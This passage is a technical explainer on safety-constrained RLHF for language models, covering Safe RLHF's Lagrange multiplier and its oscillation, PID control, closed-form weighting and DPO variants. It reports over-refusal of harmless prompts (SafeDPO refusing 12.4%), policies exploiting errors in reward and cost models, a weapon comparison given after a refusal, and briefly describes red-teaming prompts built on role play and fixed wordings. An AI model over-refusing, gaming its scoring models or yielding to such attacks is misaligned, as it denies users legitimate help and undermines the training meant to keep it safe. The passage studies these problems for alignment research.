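$$\frac{(R - \tau K) - \lambda\,(C + \tau K)}{1+\lambda} \;=\; \frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda} - \tau K,$$

so the pull toward the reference model has the same strength whatever $\lambda$ is. If only the reward carried the penalty, its weight would shrink to $\tau/(1+\lambda)$, and at $\lambda = 5$ the pull would be a sixth as strong, just when training was pushing hardest to change the policy.

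The size of this penalty differs between the two versions of the paper. In the October 2023 preprint, Dai and colleagues put half of it on each side, which gives a total weight of $\tau/2$. In the 2024 conference version, they put the full penalty on each side. Both versions list $\tau = 0.1$, so anyone reproducing the method from the text has to choose between two penalty strengths that differ by a factor of two.

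### The multiplier over five updates

Most implementations add a multiple of the excess cost to $\lambda$ and stop at zero. Safe RLHF updates the logarithm instead:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k).$$

The table applies this rule to invented costs. The limit is zero and $\lambda$ starts at 1, as in the first round of Safe RLHF. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, ten times the first-round value, to make the changes easy to see.

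| Update | Average cost | $\lambda$ before | Cost's share of the weight | $\lambda$ after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.0 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.22 |
| 2 | +1.5 | 1.22 | 55% | 1.47 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 1.47 | 59% | 1.58 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.58 | 61% | 1.46 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 1.46 | 59% | 1.17 |

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. The policy can give a full answer, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, or refuse, with a reward of −2 and a cost of −2. Ignoring the divergence penalty, the two replies score equally at $\lambda = 1.25$. During the first two updates, $\lambda$ is below that value and training favours the dangerous answer. From the third update to the fifth, training favours the refusal. After the fifth, $\lambda$ has dropped to 1.17, and training favours the dangerous answer again.

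The logarithmic rule keeps $\lambda$ above zero but also makes it slow to rise from a low value. When the excess cost is constant, $1/\lambda$ falls by roughly $\alpha J_C$ per step. With the first-round step size of 0.01 and an excess of one point, $\lambda$ needs about 50 steps to go from 1 to 2, but about 500 to go from 0.1 to 0.2. The first round lasted only about 300 steps, so a policy that became harmful again late in a round, after a long safe stretch, could face very little penalty. Dai and colleagues quadrupled the step size for the later rounds, which shortens the delay.

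### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Alpaca-7B is Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless replies to the same prompts, which let them measure improvement. In each of three rounds they collected replies from the latest model, paid crowdworkers to judge them, trained a new reward model and a new cost model, and ran the training loop. They called the three models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

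Researchers attacked the latest model to find prompts for the next round of training data, a practice called red-teaming. These prompts made up 464 of the 4,893 in the second round and 636 of the 5,550 in the third. Some attacks asked the model to play a role, to argue for the good side of something bad, or to follow a fixed wording that led into a harmful answer. Others drew out harmful refusals. For example, when asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 said it could not answer and then compared a concealed knife with a semiautomatic gun.

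The researchers also judged the attacks by a strict standard of harm. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 mentioned academic standards and less crowded schools, and the researchers counted this as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused the question and defended education for all. Many readers would prefer Beaver-v2's reply, at least if they took the question to be about selective admissions.

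Over the three rounds, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' replies in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The table shows Beaver-v3's gain over Alpaca-7B and the share of comparisons it would be expected to win with that gain on the usual Elo scale.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
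| --- | --- | --- |
| People | +363.86 (wins about 89%) | +237.98 (wins about 80%) |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 (wins about 80%) | +268.31 (wins about 82%) |

Dai and colleagues describe the GPT-4 and human judgments as almost consistent, but GPT-4 put the helpfulness gain 119 points lower than people did. Both found that the model became more helpful and more harmless. This is the most important result for the method, since a model can easily become harmless by refusing everything.

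These 2023 results come from Alpaca-7B, a small model that had learned to follow instructions but had no real safety training, so much of its harmful output was easy to remove. A current model that already refuses most dangerous requests would gain much less, and its remaining errors would be harder to find. The evaluation prompts were also mostly about harmful subjects, so the helpfulness scores are weak evidence of performance on ordinary work such as coding or summarizing. The project was cheap by industry standards. Annotation cost about $70,000 and training equipment about $120,000, and one round of training took 10 to 20 hours.

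Safe RLHF-V (2025), by members of the same group, extended the method to models that take images as well as text. It improved both safety and helpfulness by about 34%.

### Against a single preference and seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues ran two comparisons to find which parts of the method caused the gains. In both, GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat Alpaca-7B.

For one comparison, the researchers ran ordinary RLHF on the crowdworkers' single overall preferences from the first round. The model became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved significantly less than under Safe RLHF. This fits the example of the dangerous request above. With a single score, workers set the tradeoff between helpfulness and harm when they label the data, and each may set it differently.

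The other comparison kept the two separate models but trained on a weighted sum, $R - \nu C$, with the weight $\nu$ fixed in advance. Dai and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. At the two lowest and three highest values, training improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. The researchers attribute Safe RLHF's advantage to its changing multiplier, which falls once the policy meets the cost limit, so training doesn't keep pushing for more harmlessness. A fixed weight between the tested values might have done as well.

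### Why the multiplier oscillates

In the invented trace, $\lambda$ was highest at the fourth update, when the policy had already met the limit. At the fifth, cost was well below the limit, but $\lambda$ was still almost as high as at the third, when cost was above it. The rule for updating $\lambda$ causes this lag. $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as cost is over the limit, even if cost is falling quickly, so it peaks at about the moment when the policy crosses the limit. Training then makes the policy more harmless than the limit requires, $\lambda$ falls for too long, and harm returns.

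Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern from control engineering. The usual update adds up all past excess cost, which makes it an integral controller. When such a controller is badly tuned, its output lags a quarter of a cycle behind the error it is meant to correct. Stooke et al. saw the same lag between cost and $\lambda$ in their training runs, and found oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in a majority of the Safety Gym environments.

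An analysis from 1988 that they build on explains the cycle. Let $x$ be the policy's parameters, $f$ the negative of the reward and $g$ the excess cost. Training moves $x$ downhill on $f + \lambda g$, while $\lambda$ grows at the rate $\alpha g$. Combining the two equations gives

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\, \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term pulls the policy back toward the limit, and $A$, which depends on the curvature of reward and cost, acts as the friction. Strong curvature makes the oscillation die out, but with no curvature the policy would oscillate around the limit forever.

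Safe RLHF adds a further delay by averaging cost over recent batches. The average partly reflects an older policy, so $\lambda$ responds later to changes in behaviour. Without averaging, however, $\lambda$ would respond to noise, because the cost of a single batch depends heavily on which prompts it contains.

### Borrowing from control theory

The remedy of Stooke and colleagues is the PID controller, which engineers use for everything from ovens to aircraft. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. With $e_k$ for the excess cost at step $k$, and a plus sign marking quantities that training keeps from going below zero, the new rule is

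$$\lambda_k = \big(K_P\, e_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\, \partial_k\big)_+, \qquad I_k = (I_{k-1} + e_k)_+.$$

$I_k$ is the accumulated excess, which the old rule relied on. The proportional term responds to the current excess and adds a friction term to the spring equation. The derivative term $\partial_k$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell, so it can raise $\lambda$ before the policy reaches the limit.

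The next table applies the rule to the same five invented costs, with $\lambda$ starting at 1, $K_I = 0.1$ and no derivative term.

| Excess cost | $\lambda$ from the integral term alone | $\lambda$ with $K_P = 0.3$ added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +2.0 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| +1.5 | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| +0.5 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| −0.5 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| −1.5 | 1.20 | 0.75 |

With the proportional term, $\lambda$ is highest when the excess cost is large and starts falling before the policy reaches the limit. In real training, the costs would change in response to $\lambda$.

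Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on simulated robots, including a four-legged one with twelve joints. The proportional term damped the oscillations, and it reduced total violations over a wide range of $K_I$ values in all four environments where they varied $K_I$. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, but it made the weight on cost jump between its extremes, and the robots earned less reward.

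They also corrected for the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy unchanged but make the right $\lambda$ ten times larger, so every setting of the controller would be wrong. They therefore rescaled the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part. In their tests, training then ran almost identically with rewards a hundred times apart in scale. The same problem could arise in Safe RLHF, which trains new reward and cost models for every round. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues also penalized large scores in both models, and nothing ensures that the two sets of scores shrink equally. A $\lambda$ of 1 may therefore weight cost against reward differently in each round.

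Later tests of PID control are less encouraging. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. When a simulated car had to drive to a goal, both methods earned a reward of 2.91, with an average cost of 13.72 for PID and 16.65 for the ordinary method. PID did worse at the extreme, with the top 1% of its costs starting at 83, compared with 64 for the ordinary method.

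Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simple robot on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, testing 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ on each. The best value differed between tasks, and reward fell when $\lambda$ was higher, so a value tuned on one task was no guide to another. The ordinary automatic update of $\lambda$ matched the best fixed value on two tasks and beat it on the other two, apparently because training raised reward first and corrected for cost later.

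They then compared the ordinary update with one that added a proportional term but no derivative term. The table shows the best reward within the limit and how often cost exceeded the limit after the robot had first met it.

| Task | Ordinary: best reward | Ordinary: time over limit | Proportional added: best reward | Proportional added: time over limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
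| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | never met the limit | never met the limit |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control moves the stability problem to the choice of settings. Their test is fairly weak, though, because they tried only one configuration, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ both at 0.0001, while the ordinary update had a step size of 0.035. By their formulas, $\lambda$ accumulated excess cost 350 times more slowly under PID control, which may fully explain the failure on the Goal task. Stooke and colleagues had used $K_P$ values of 0.1 to 1. The results do support the narrower claim that PID control can't be expected to work without tuning.

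The ordinary method is just as sensitive to its settings. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a toolkit that some of the Safe RLHF researchers helped to build, warns that a high starting value or step size for $\lambda$ may reduce reward, while a low one may lead to constraint violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates unknown disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary update and PID control are both special cases of this controller. It reduced oscillation, but its tests were also in simulation. None of these experiments involved a language model, so it is still unknown how badly $\lambda$ oscillates in a run as short as Safe RLHF's and whether better control would help.

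### The model at the end of training

Oscillation during a chatbot's training does not harm users, but training may stop when the policy is at a bad point in the cycle. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the standard theory covers only the average over training. To deploy that average, a developer would have to keep every intermediate model and pick one at random for each conversation. Developers usually release a single model, which in Li and colleagues' analysis is the last one.

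Their example is a game in which one player chooses $x$ to maximize $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take small steps at the same time, they circle the solution and drift away from it. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step, or 64% over a hundred steps, even though the average of their positions stays much closer to zero. The game is a worst case because it has no curvature to damp this motion. The divergence penalty in RLHF adds some damping, and the theory doesn't show that ordinary updates would fail there, only that they aren't guaranteed to work.

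One way to avoid the circling is to find $\lambda$ before training the policy. For any fixed $\lambda$, the ideal policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times $e^{S/\tau}$, where $S$ is the reply's reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. Developers can use this formula to search for the right $\lambda$ and then train once. But a real network may be unable to reach the ideal policy, so the $\lambda$ found this way may not suit it. Another way is to train the policy almost to completion for each value of $\lambda$, which takes a lot of compute.

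Li and colleagues instead keep the alternating steps and add a prediction. In each iteration, the algorithm first predicts the next policy and $\lambda$. It then returns to its starting point and takes the actual step, updating the policy using the predicted $\lambda$ and $\lambda$ using the predicted policy. This reduces the circling because each update accounts for the other's expected change. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if some policy meets the limit with a margin, scores are bounded, and the reference model gives every reply a nonzero probability. This proof assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over replies. For real networks, they prove only that the last policy ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent.

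As a simpler safeguard, Dai and colleagues chose among Safe RLHF models from different training steps instead of automatically keeping the last one. Using a small human evaluation and reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds, they picked a model that was well trained but had not yet begun to exploit errors in its scoring models. They warn that continued training against the same reward and cost models easily leads to such exploitation. They selected models the same way for the methods they compared with Safe RLHF, so the comparison was fair, but the 2.45% figure describes a model that people had picked partly for its safety. Spoor and colleagues also suggest choosing the best model from a run, since Lagrangian methods only approach the limit over time. This is easy for a robot in a simulator, where the true cost of each candidate is available, but for a language model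 the choice depends on how accurate the human evaluation and learned scores are.

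## Whether a constraint differs from a weighted sum

Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ throughout training, but in theory a single fixed $\lambda$ would produce the same policy. The best policy within a cost limit also maximizes a weighted sum, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, for one particular value of $\lambda$. Several groups have used this result to simplify training. If a limit and a weight can produce the same policy, the advantage of the limit has to lie in how developers arrive at the weight.

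### The closed form

Hold $\lambda$ fixed and write $S(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$ for a reply's combined score. Training maximizes the average of $S$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. (This $\beta$ is the strength of the divergence penalty, which the formulas above call $\tau$.) The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by the exponential of the score:

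$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}.$$

The number $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Substituting this formula into the definition of the divergence gives, for any policy $\pi$ and any prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[S] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z_\lambda - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda).$$

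Only the last term depends on $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$ and negative otherwise, so no other policy does better.

Now suppose that for some positive $\lambda$ the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$ lands exactly on a limit of zero. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average reward minus its divergence penalty, and $C(\pi)$ for its average cost. Then every policy $\pi$ within the limit satisfies

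$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) - \lambda C(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_\lambda) - \lambda C(\pi_\lambda) \;=\; J(\pi_\lambda).$$

The first step holds because $C(\pi)$ is zero or negative, the second because $\pi_\lambda$ maximizes the weighted sum, and the third because $C(\pi_\lambda)$ is zero. Maximizing the weighted sum with this $\lambda$ therefore gives the best policy that the limit allows.

### An example with three replies

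Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the reference model has three possible replies, each with probability one third. A refusal has reward 0 and cost −2, a safe but partial answer has reward 1 and cost −1, and a harmful answer has reward 3 and cost 2. Let $\beta = 1$ and the limit on average cost be zero.

| $\lambda$ | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Average reward | Average cost |
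| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 11% | 84% | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| 0.61 | 24% | 35% | 41% | 1.59 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.89 | −0.96 |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | 0.28 | −1.71 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the policy mostly gives the harmful answer. Average cost falls as $\lambda$ grows and reaches zero at about $\lambda = 0.61$, so that row shows the constrained optimum. The policy still gives the harmful answer 41% of the time there, because the negative costs of the other two replies offset its positive cost.

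The reference model gave the harmful answer only 33% of the time, and its average cost of −0.33 already met the limit. Training then raised reward by making the harmful answer more frequent, which the limit left room for. At $\lambda = 0.61$, the harmful answer has the highest combined score, 1.78, compared with 1.61 for the safe answer and 1.22 for the refusal.

### Finding the weight before training

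Safe RLHF learns $\lambda$ and the policy together, which causes the oscillation described above. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, separate the two. For a limit of zero, they define the dual function

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big].$$

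This is the highest value the weighted sum can reach for each $\lambda$. Its slope is minus the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$, so $g$ falls while the policy exceeds the limit and rises once the policy is under it. The right $\lambda$ is the one that minimizes $g$. In the three-reply example, $g$ is 2.07 at $\lambda = 0$, 1.56 at 0.61 and 1.76 at 1. Because $g$ is convex, a simple search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest point.

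The formula needs only replies from the reference model, so developers can evaluate it before training the policy. Huang and colleagues drew 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and scored them with the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They then minimized $g$ and trained the policy once on the resulting combined score.

They repeated this for eight limits of different strictness. For each $\lambda$, the cost predicted by the search was close to the trained model's cost, and the trained models came close to meeting their limits. The same cost model produced both the predictions and the measurements, so the experiment supports the mathematics but doesn't show that people would find the replies safer.

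Their limit also differs from the one in Safe RLHF, because it requires the policy to beat the reference model's average safety score by a set margin. If the cost model adds the same offset to the scores of all replies to a prompt, the offset cancels in this comparison, so developers no longer need labels to set the scale's zero point. However, such a limit guarantees only an improvement on the reference model, not a particular level of safety.

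The search's estimate of $\lambda$ settled after about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 replies per prompt, mainly for strict limits. This is probably because meeting a strict limit takes replies that the reference model seldom gives, so a small sample misses most of them and the search compensates with a larger penalty.

### Training without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs the closed form in reverse. Solving the formula for the score gives

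$$S(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z_\lambda(x).$$

The $Z$ term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that a person prefers one reply to another then depends only on the policy and the reference model. DPO trains the policy to predict the recorded preferences, much like training a classifier. It needs no critics, draws no new replies during training, and in its ordinary form needs no reward model.

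Cost limits are hard to use with DPO because it trains directly on preference comparisons, and Safe RLHF's crowdworkers never compared replies on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Researchers have found several ways to solve this problem.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the reward and cost models and use them to relabel the data. For a given $\lambda$, they compute the combined score of each reply in a pair and sample the winner with the Bradley-Terry probability. They run DPO on the new labels, measure the average cost of the resulting model's replies, adjust $\lambda$ and repeat. This avoids reinforcement learning but requires a training run for each value of $\lambda$.

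They tested models on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails with a limit of zero, and scored the replies with reward and cost models.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

The last row shows the best policy within the limit, and it earns far more reward than the Safe RLHF model, which overshot the limit by a wide margin. However, its costs had a reported spread of 16.70 around the average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, nearly half of this model's replies had a cost above zero, the level that counts as harmful. A figure like the 41% in the three-reply example could therefore occur with a real model.

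*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) splits the reweighting into two steps. Because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, reweighting the reference model by reward and cost together gives the same result as reweighting it by reward and then reweighting the new model by cost. The paper's method, SACPO, therefore trains for helpfulness first, then uses the resulting model as the reference for safety training with a penalty strength of $\beta/\lambda$. In the three-reply example, the first step gives the 4%, 11% and 84% in the table's top row. The second multiplies them by 3.40, 1.84 and 0.29 and rescales the results, which gives 24%, 35% and 41%.

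SACPO needs no reward model or cost model. The helpfulness data and the safety data can cover different prompts, and a developer can begin from an existing helpful model. When GPT-4 compared the models with their common starting point, the better versions of SACPO beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The order of the helpfulness and safety steps doesn't matter in theory and usually made little difference in practice, but some settings produced noticeable gaps that the researchers could not explain.

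SACPO doesn't learn $\lambda$, so Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values. To search with less compute, they trained one purely helpful model and one overly cautious model with $\lambda = 10$, then averaged the two models' weights in different proportions. This worked well in their tests, though the theory does not cover it.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also begin with a model trained for helpfulness, which they use in place of a reward model while training on the harm comparisons. They train two models instead of Safe RLHF's three, which saves memory. Their loss, which they present as new, is the same one SACPO uses when its second step runs DPO, because the reference model cancels out of their formula. For a fixed $\lambda$, the two methods differ only in details such as which model the second step starts from.

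The main addition is a rule for updating $\lambda$. In theory, people label samples of the current policy's replies as safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe labels gives an estimate of the cost. In their experiments, Du and colleagues avoided the expense of labelling by using a published cost model from the Safe RLHF project. Less than an hour of further training with this rule substantially improved the results of a model trained with $\lambda = 2$. The final model beat every rival on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but the third-round Safe RLHF model did better on Safe RLHF's own test prompts. Another cost model from the same project did the scoring, which probably favours a method that used a closely related model to set $\lambda$.

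*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops $\lambda$ by returning to the stronger requirement that every reply be safe. It gives every unsafe reply a reward of minus infinity, so the closed form assigns it zero probability and leaves the safe replies in their usual proportions. In the three-reply example, the policy would give the safe answer 73% of the time and refuse 27% of the time.

To train toward this, Kim and colleagues edit the helpfulness data using the safe/unsafe labels. They keep a pair as it is if the preferred reply is safe, swap the two replies if only the other reply is safe, and discard the pair if both are unsafe. Then they run DPO on the edited data, optionally adjusting the training to separate safe replies further from unsafe ones. They train only the language model, with no reward or cost model.

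Five human annotators judged replies to 100 questions and gave SafeDPO a safety score of 0.943 and a helpfulness score of 0.499, compared with 0.932 and 0.497 for Safe RLHF. Most of SafeDPO's safety gain comes from the swapping. When the researchers only removed the pairs in which the preferred reply was unsafe, 26.5% of replies to the dangerous prompts in XSTest were harmless, compared with 100% for SafeDPO.

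On the harmless prompts in XSTest, however, SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of requests, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict requirement. But the closed form removes unsafe replies without changing the balance between safe answers and refusals, so the extra refusals must come from how a real network generalizes. It may learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

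### Applying the weight while the model writes

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and apply the trade-off to its output. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this with LARA, introduced in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They sample replies to a small set of prompts and minimize the same dual function as Huang and colleagues. Average cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises, so they can find the right $\lambda$ by bisection. They then use the combined score in an existing method for steering output. The simplest is best-of-N, which draws N replies and returns the one with the highest score.

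In tests with a small Llama model, the search gave $\lambda = 0.6$. Smaller values violated the cost limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. LARA with best-of-N achieved the best balance among the methods that don't change the model's weights, although Safe RLHF did better still. LARA avoids training a policy, but it has to generate and score N replies for each answer.

Chittepu and colleagues say that for best-of-N this $\lambda$ corresponds exactly to the constrained optimum, but that can't hold in general, because best-of-N doesn't reproduce the probabilities in the closed form. In the three-reply example with $\lambda = 0.61$, the harmful answer has the highest score, so best-of-N returns it whenever it is drawn. That happens 56% of the time with two draws and more than 99% of the time with sixteen, where the average cost is almost 2. LARA met its limit on real prompts,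 so the mismatch was evidently small there, but a developer should check the cost again for the N in use.

The methods divide up as follows.

| Method | How developers set $\lambda$ | What they train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | Automatic updates during training | Reward model, cost model, policy and two critics |
| One-shot dualization | One-variable search before training | Reward model, cost model and policy |
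| Constrained DPO | Repeated training, with an update after each run | Reward model, cost model and several policies |
| SACPO | Trial of several values | A helpful model, then the final policy |
| Primal-dual DPO | Trial, or updates with a borrowed cost model | A helpful model, then the final policy |
| SafeDPO | No $\lambda$ | Policy only |
| LARA | One-variable search | Reward model and cost model |

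Comparisons between these methods often use GPT models as judges, which don't clearly separate helpfulness from safety. In the LARA experiments, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models' scores. GPT-4o-mini's judgments also barely differed between best-of-N replies chosen with different values of $\lambda$. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the reward and cost models are better judges of the trade-off. However, changing $\lambda$ may have changed the reward and cost scores without changing the replies in ways that matter to a reader.

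Wachi and colleagues noticed early on that GPT-4 rated very cautious models as more helpful than the researchers did, so they tested helpfulness only on ordinary prompts. In the SafeDPO experiments, GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful model, but human annotators preferred the model without safety training, by 0.868 to 0.499. A developer who picks a weight using GPT-4's ratings would probably make the model too cautious.

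### The argument for constraints

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use constraints instead of fixed weights whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Their argument covers deep learning in general, with Safe RLHF as an example. They accept that a weighted sum can replace a constraint when the problem is convex and developers know the right weight, but argue that neither condition usually holds in deep learning.

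A simple example shows that there may be no right weight. Suppose we minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while requiring $\sin x$ to be at most $\epsilon$, where $0 < \epsilon < 1$. The solution is the point where $\sin x = \epsilon$. If we minimize $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead, the solution is always at one end of the interval. For $c$ below 1 it is $x = \pi/2$, which violates the limit. For $c$ above 1 it is $x = 0$, which meets the limit but gives the largest possible value of $\cos x$.

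The three-reply example behaves in the same way without the divergence penalty. The best policy within the limit then gives the harmful answer a third of the time and the safe answer otherwise. The policy that maximises a weighted sum always gives the harmful answer when $\lambda$ is below 2/3 and never gives it when $\lambda$ is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, every mixture of the two answers scores the same, so maximising the sum doesn't determine the right mixture. The divergence penalty removes this problem by making the optimum unique.

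So the objection doesn't apply to the idealized problem, in which the policy can be any probability distribution over replies. It may apply to real networks, whose behaviour depends on their parameters in a non-convex way. A changing multiplier doesn't fully solve the problem, because the ordinary Lagrangian method fails to converge on the cosine example. Ramirez and colleagues had to add the proportional control that Stooke and colleagues had used for robots.

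Their second point, that finding the right weight takes many training runs, has better evidence. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for updating a multiplier, 15 reached it. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight, but each trial is a full training run. In an earlier experiment on removing half of a network's connections, finding the weight took seven runs, while a constrained method took one.

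In Safe RLHF, a multiplier that changed during training beat seven fixed weights, but later work on language models has weakened the case for adjusting it. Huang and colleagues found $\lambda$ from a sample of replies and a one-dimensional search, then trained with that weight fixed. They still started from a limit, so their work supports stating the goal as a constraint, but not the view that the multiplier must change during training.

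Supporters of constraints also point out that a good weight doesn't carry over from one setting to another. In the three-reply example, the weight of 0.61 is right for $\beta = 1$. If the developer reduces $\beta$ to 0.1, the right weight is 0.69, and keeping 0.61 gives the harmful answer 83% of the time, with an average cost of 1.50. If retraining the cost model doubles all its scores, the old weight is too strong, so the policy refuses 51% of the time and average reward falls from 1.59 to 0.64. With a limit of zero, a method that adjusts $\lambda$ would halve it and reach the same policy as before.

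Rescaling the cost scores leaves a constraint unchanged only if its limit is zero. Safe RLHF used a limit of −3 in its later rounds, and doubling the scores would make that limit half as strict.

Changes in the prompts are an argument against constraints, because the best policy under a limit on average cost depends on the mix of prompts, as in Szepesvári's two-state problem. Suppose half of the training prompts are the dangerous request from the example and half are innocent questions to which every reply has a cost of −2. The average cost is then below zero even at $\lambda = 0$, so the constraint has no effect and the policy gives the harmful answer 84% of the time. The right weight has changed with the data, consistent with the argument, but the old weight gave safer replies. This problem can affect any developer who mixes safety prompts with ordinary ones.

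The remaining premise is that people can state a limit more easily than a weight. Ramirez and colleagues connect this to accountability. Others can check and dispute a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes it does so openly. Lowering a weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. This is a good argument for limits in units that people understand, such as a maximum share of harmful replies or a memory budget.

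A limit on an average learned score is harder to interpret. In the example, requiring an average cost of at most zero still permits 41% harmful answers. Someone who wanted at most 1% would need to know that this corresponds to an average cost of about −1.65 and a weight of about 1.8. They might as well tune the weight directly and count the harmful answers.

The developer could instead limit the share of harmful replies, with a cost of 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. The closed form still applies. When the limit on the average score is tight enough to bring harmful answers down to 1%, the policy refuses 68% of the time and gives the safe answer 31% of the time. With a 1% limit on the share, it gives the safe answer 72% of the time, because very safe and merely safe replies have the same cost. Learning from such a cost may be difficult in practice, since Dai and colleagues found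 that a plain safety classifier gave poor guidance in training.

Ramirez and colleagues raise several objections to their own position. They accept that a penalty is better for something a developer merely wants to discourage, or for a measure with no clear threshold, and that tuning a weight often gives adequate results. They also note that a model may meet a limit on its training data but exceed it on new data, although a penalty would have the same problem.

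The objection about preferences is the most relevant to Safe RLHF. If avoiding harm is non-negotiable, a developer should not accept any harmful reply in return for helpfulness. Ramirez and colleagues warn that under a fixed weight, a language model that should produce no unsafe replies may produce a few for a modest gain in helpfulness. Safe RLHF also allows this trade, at a rate of $\lambda$ points of reward per point of cost, because its limit applies only to average cost.

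### How OpenAI combines the two signals

OpenAI has published two methods that put safety into the reward and set no limit on average cost. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes the older one, which starts with written rules about how the model should respond to each kind of request. When the model should refuse outright, a simplified rule gives a short apology with a statement that the model can't help the top rank, 7. A refusal loses a point for each flaw, such as judgemental language, and any refusal that contains forbidden content gets the lowest rank, 1.

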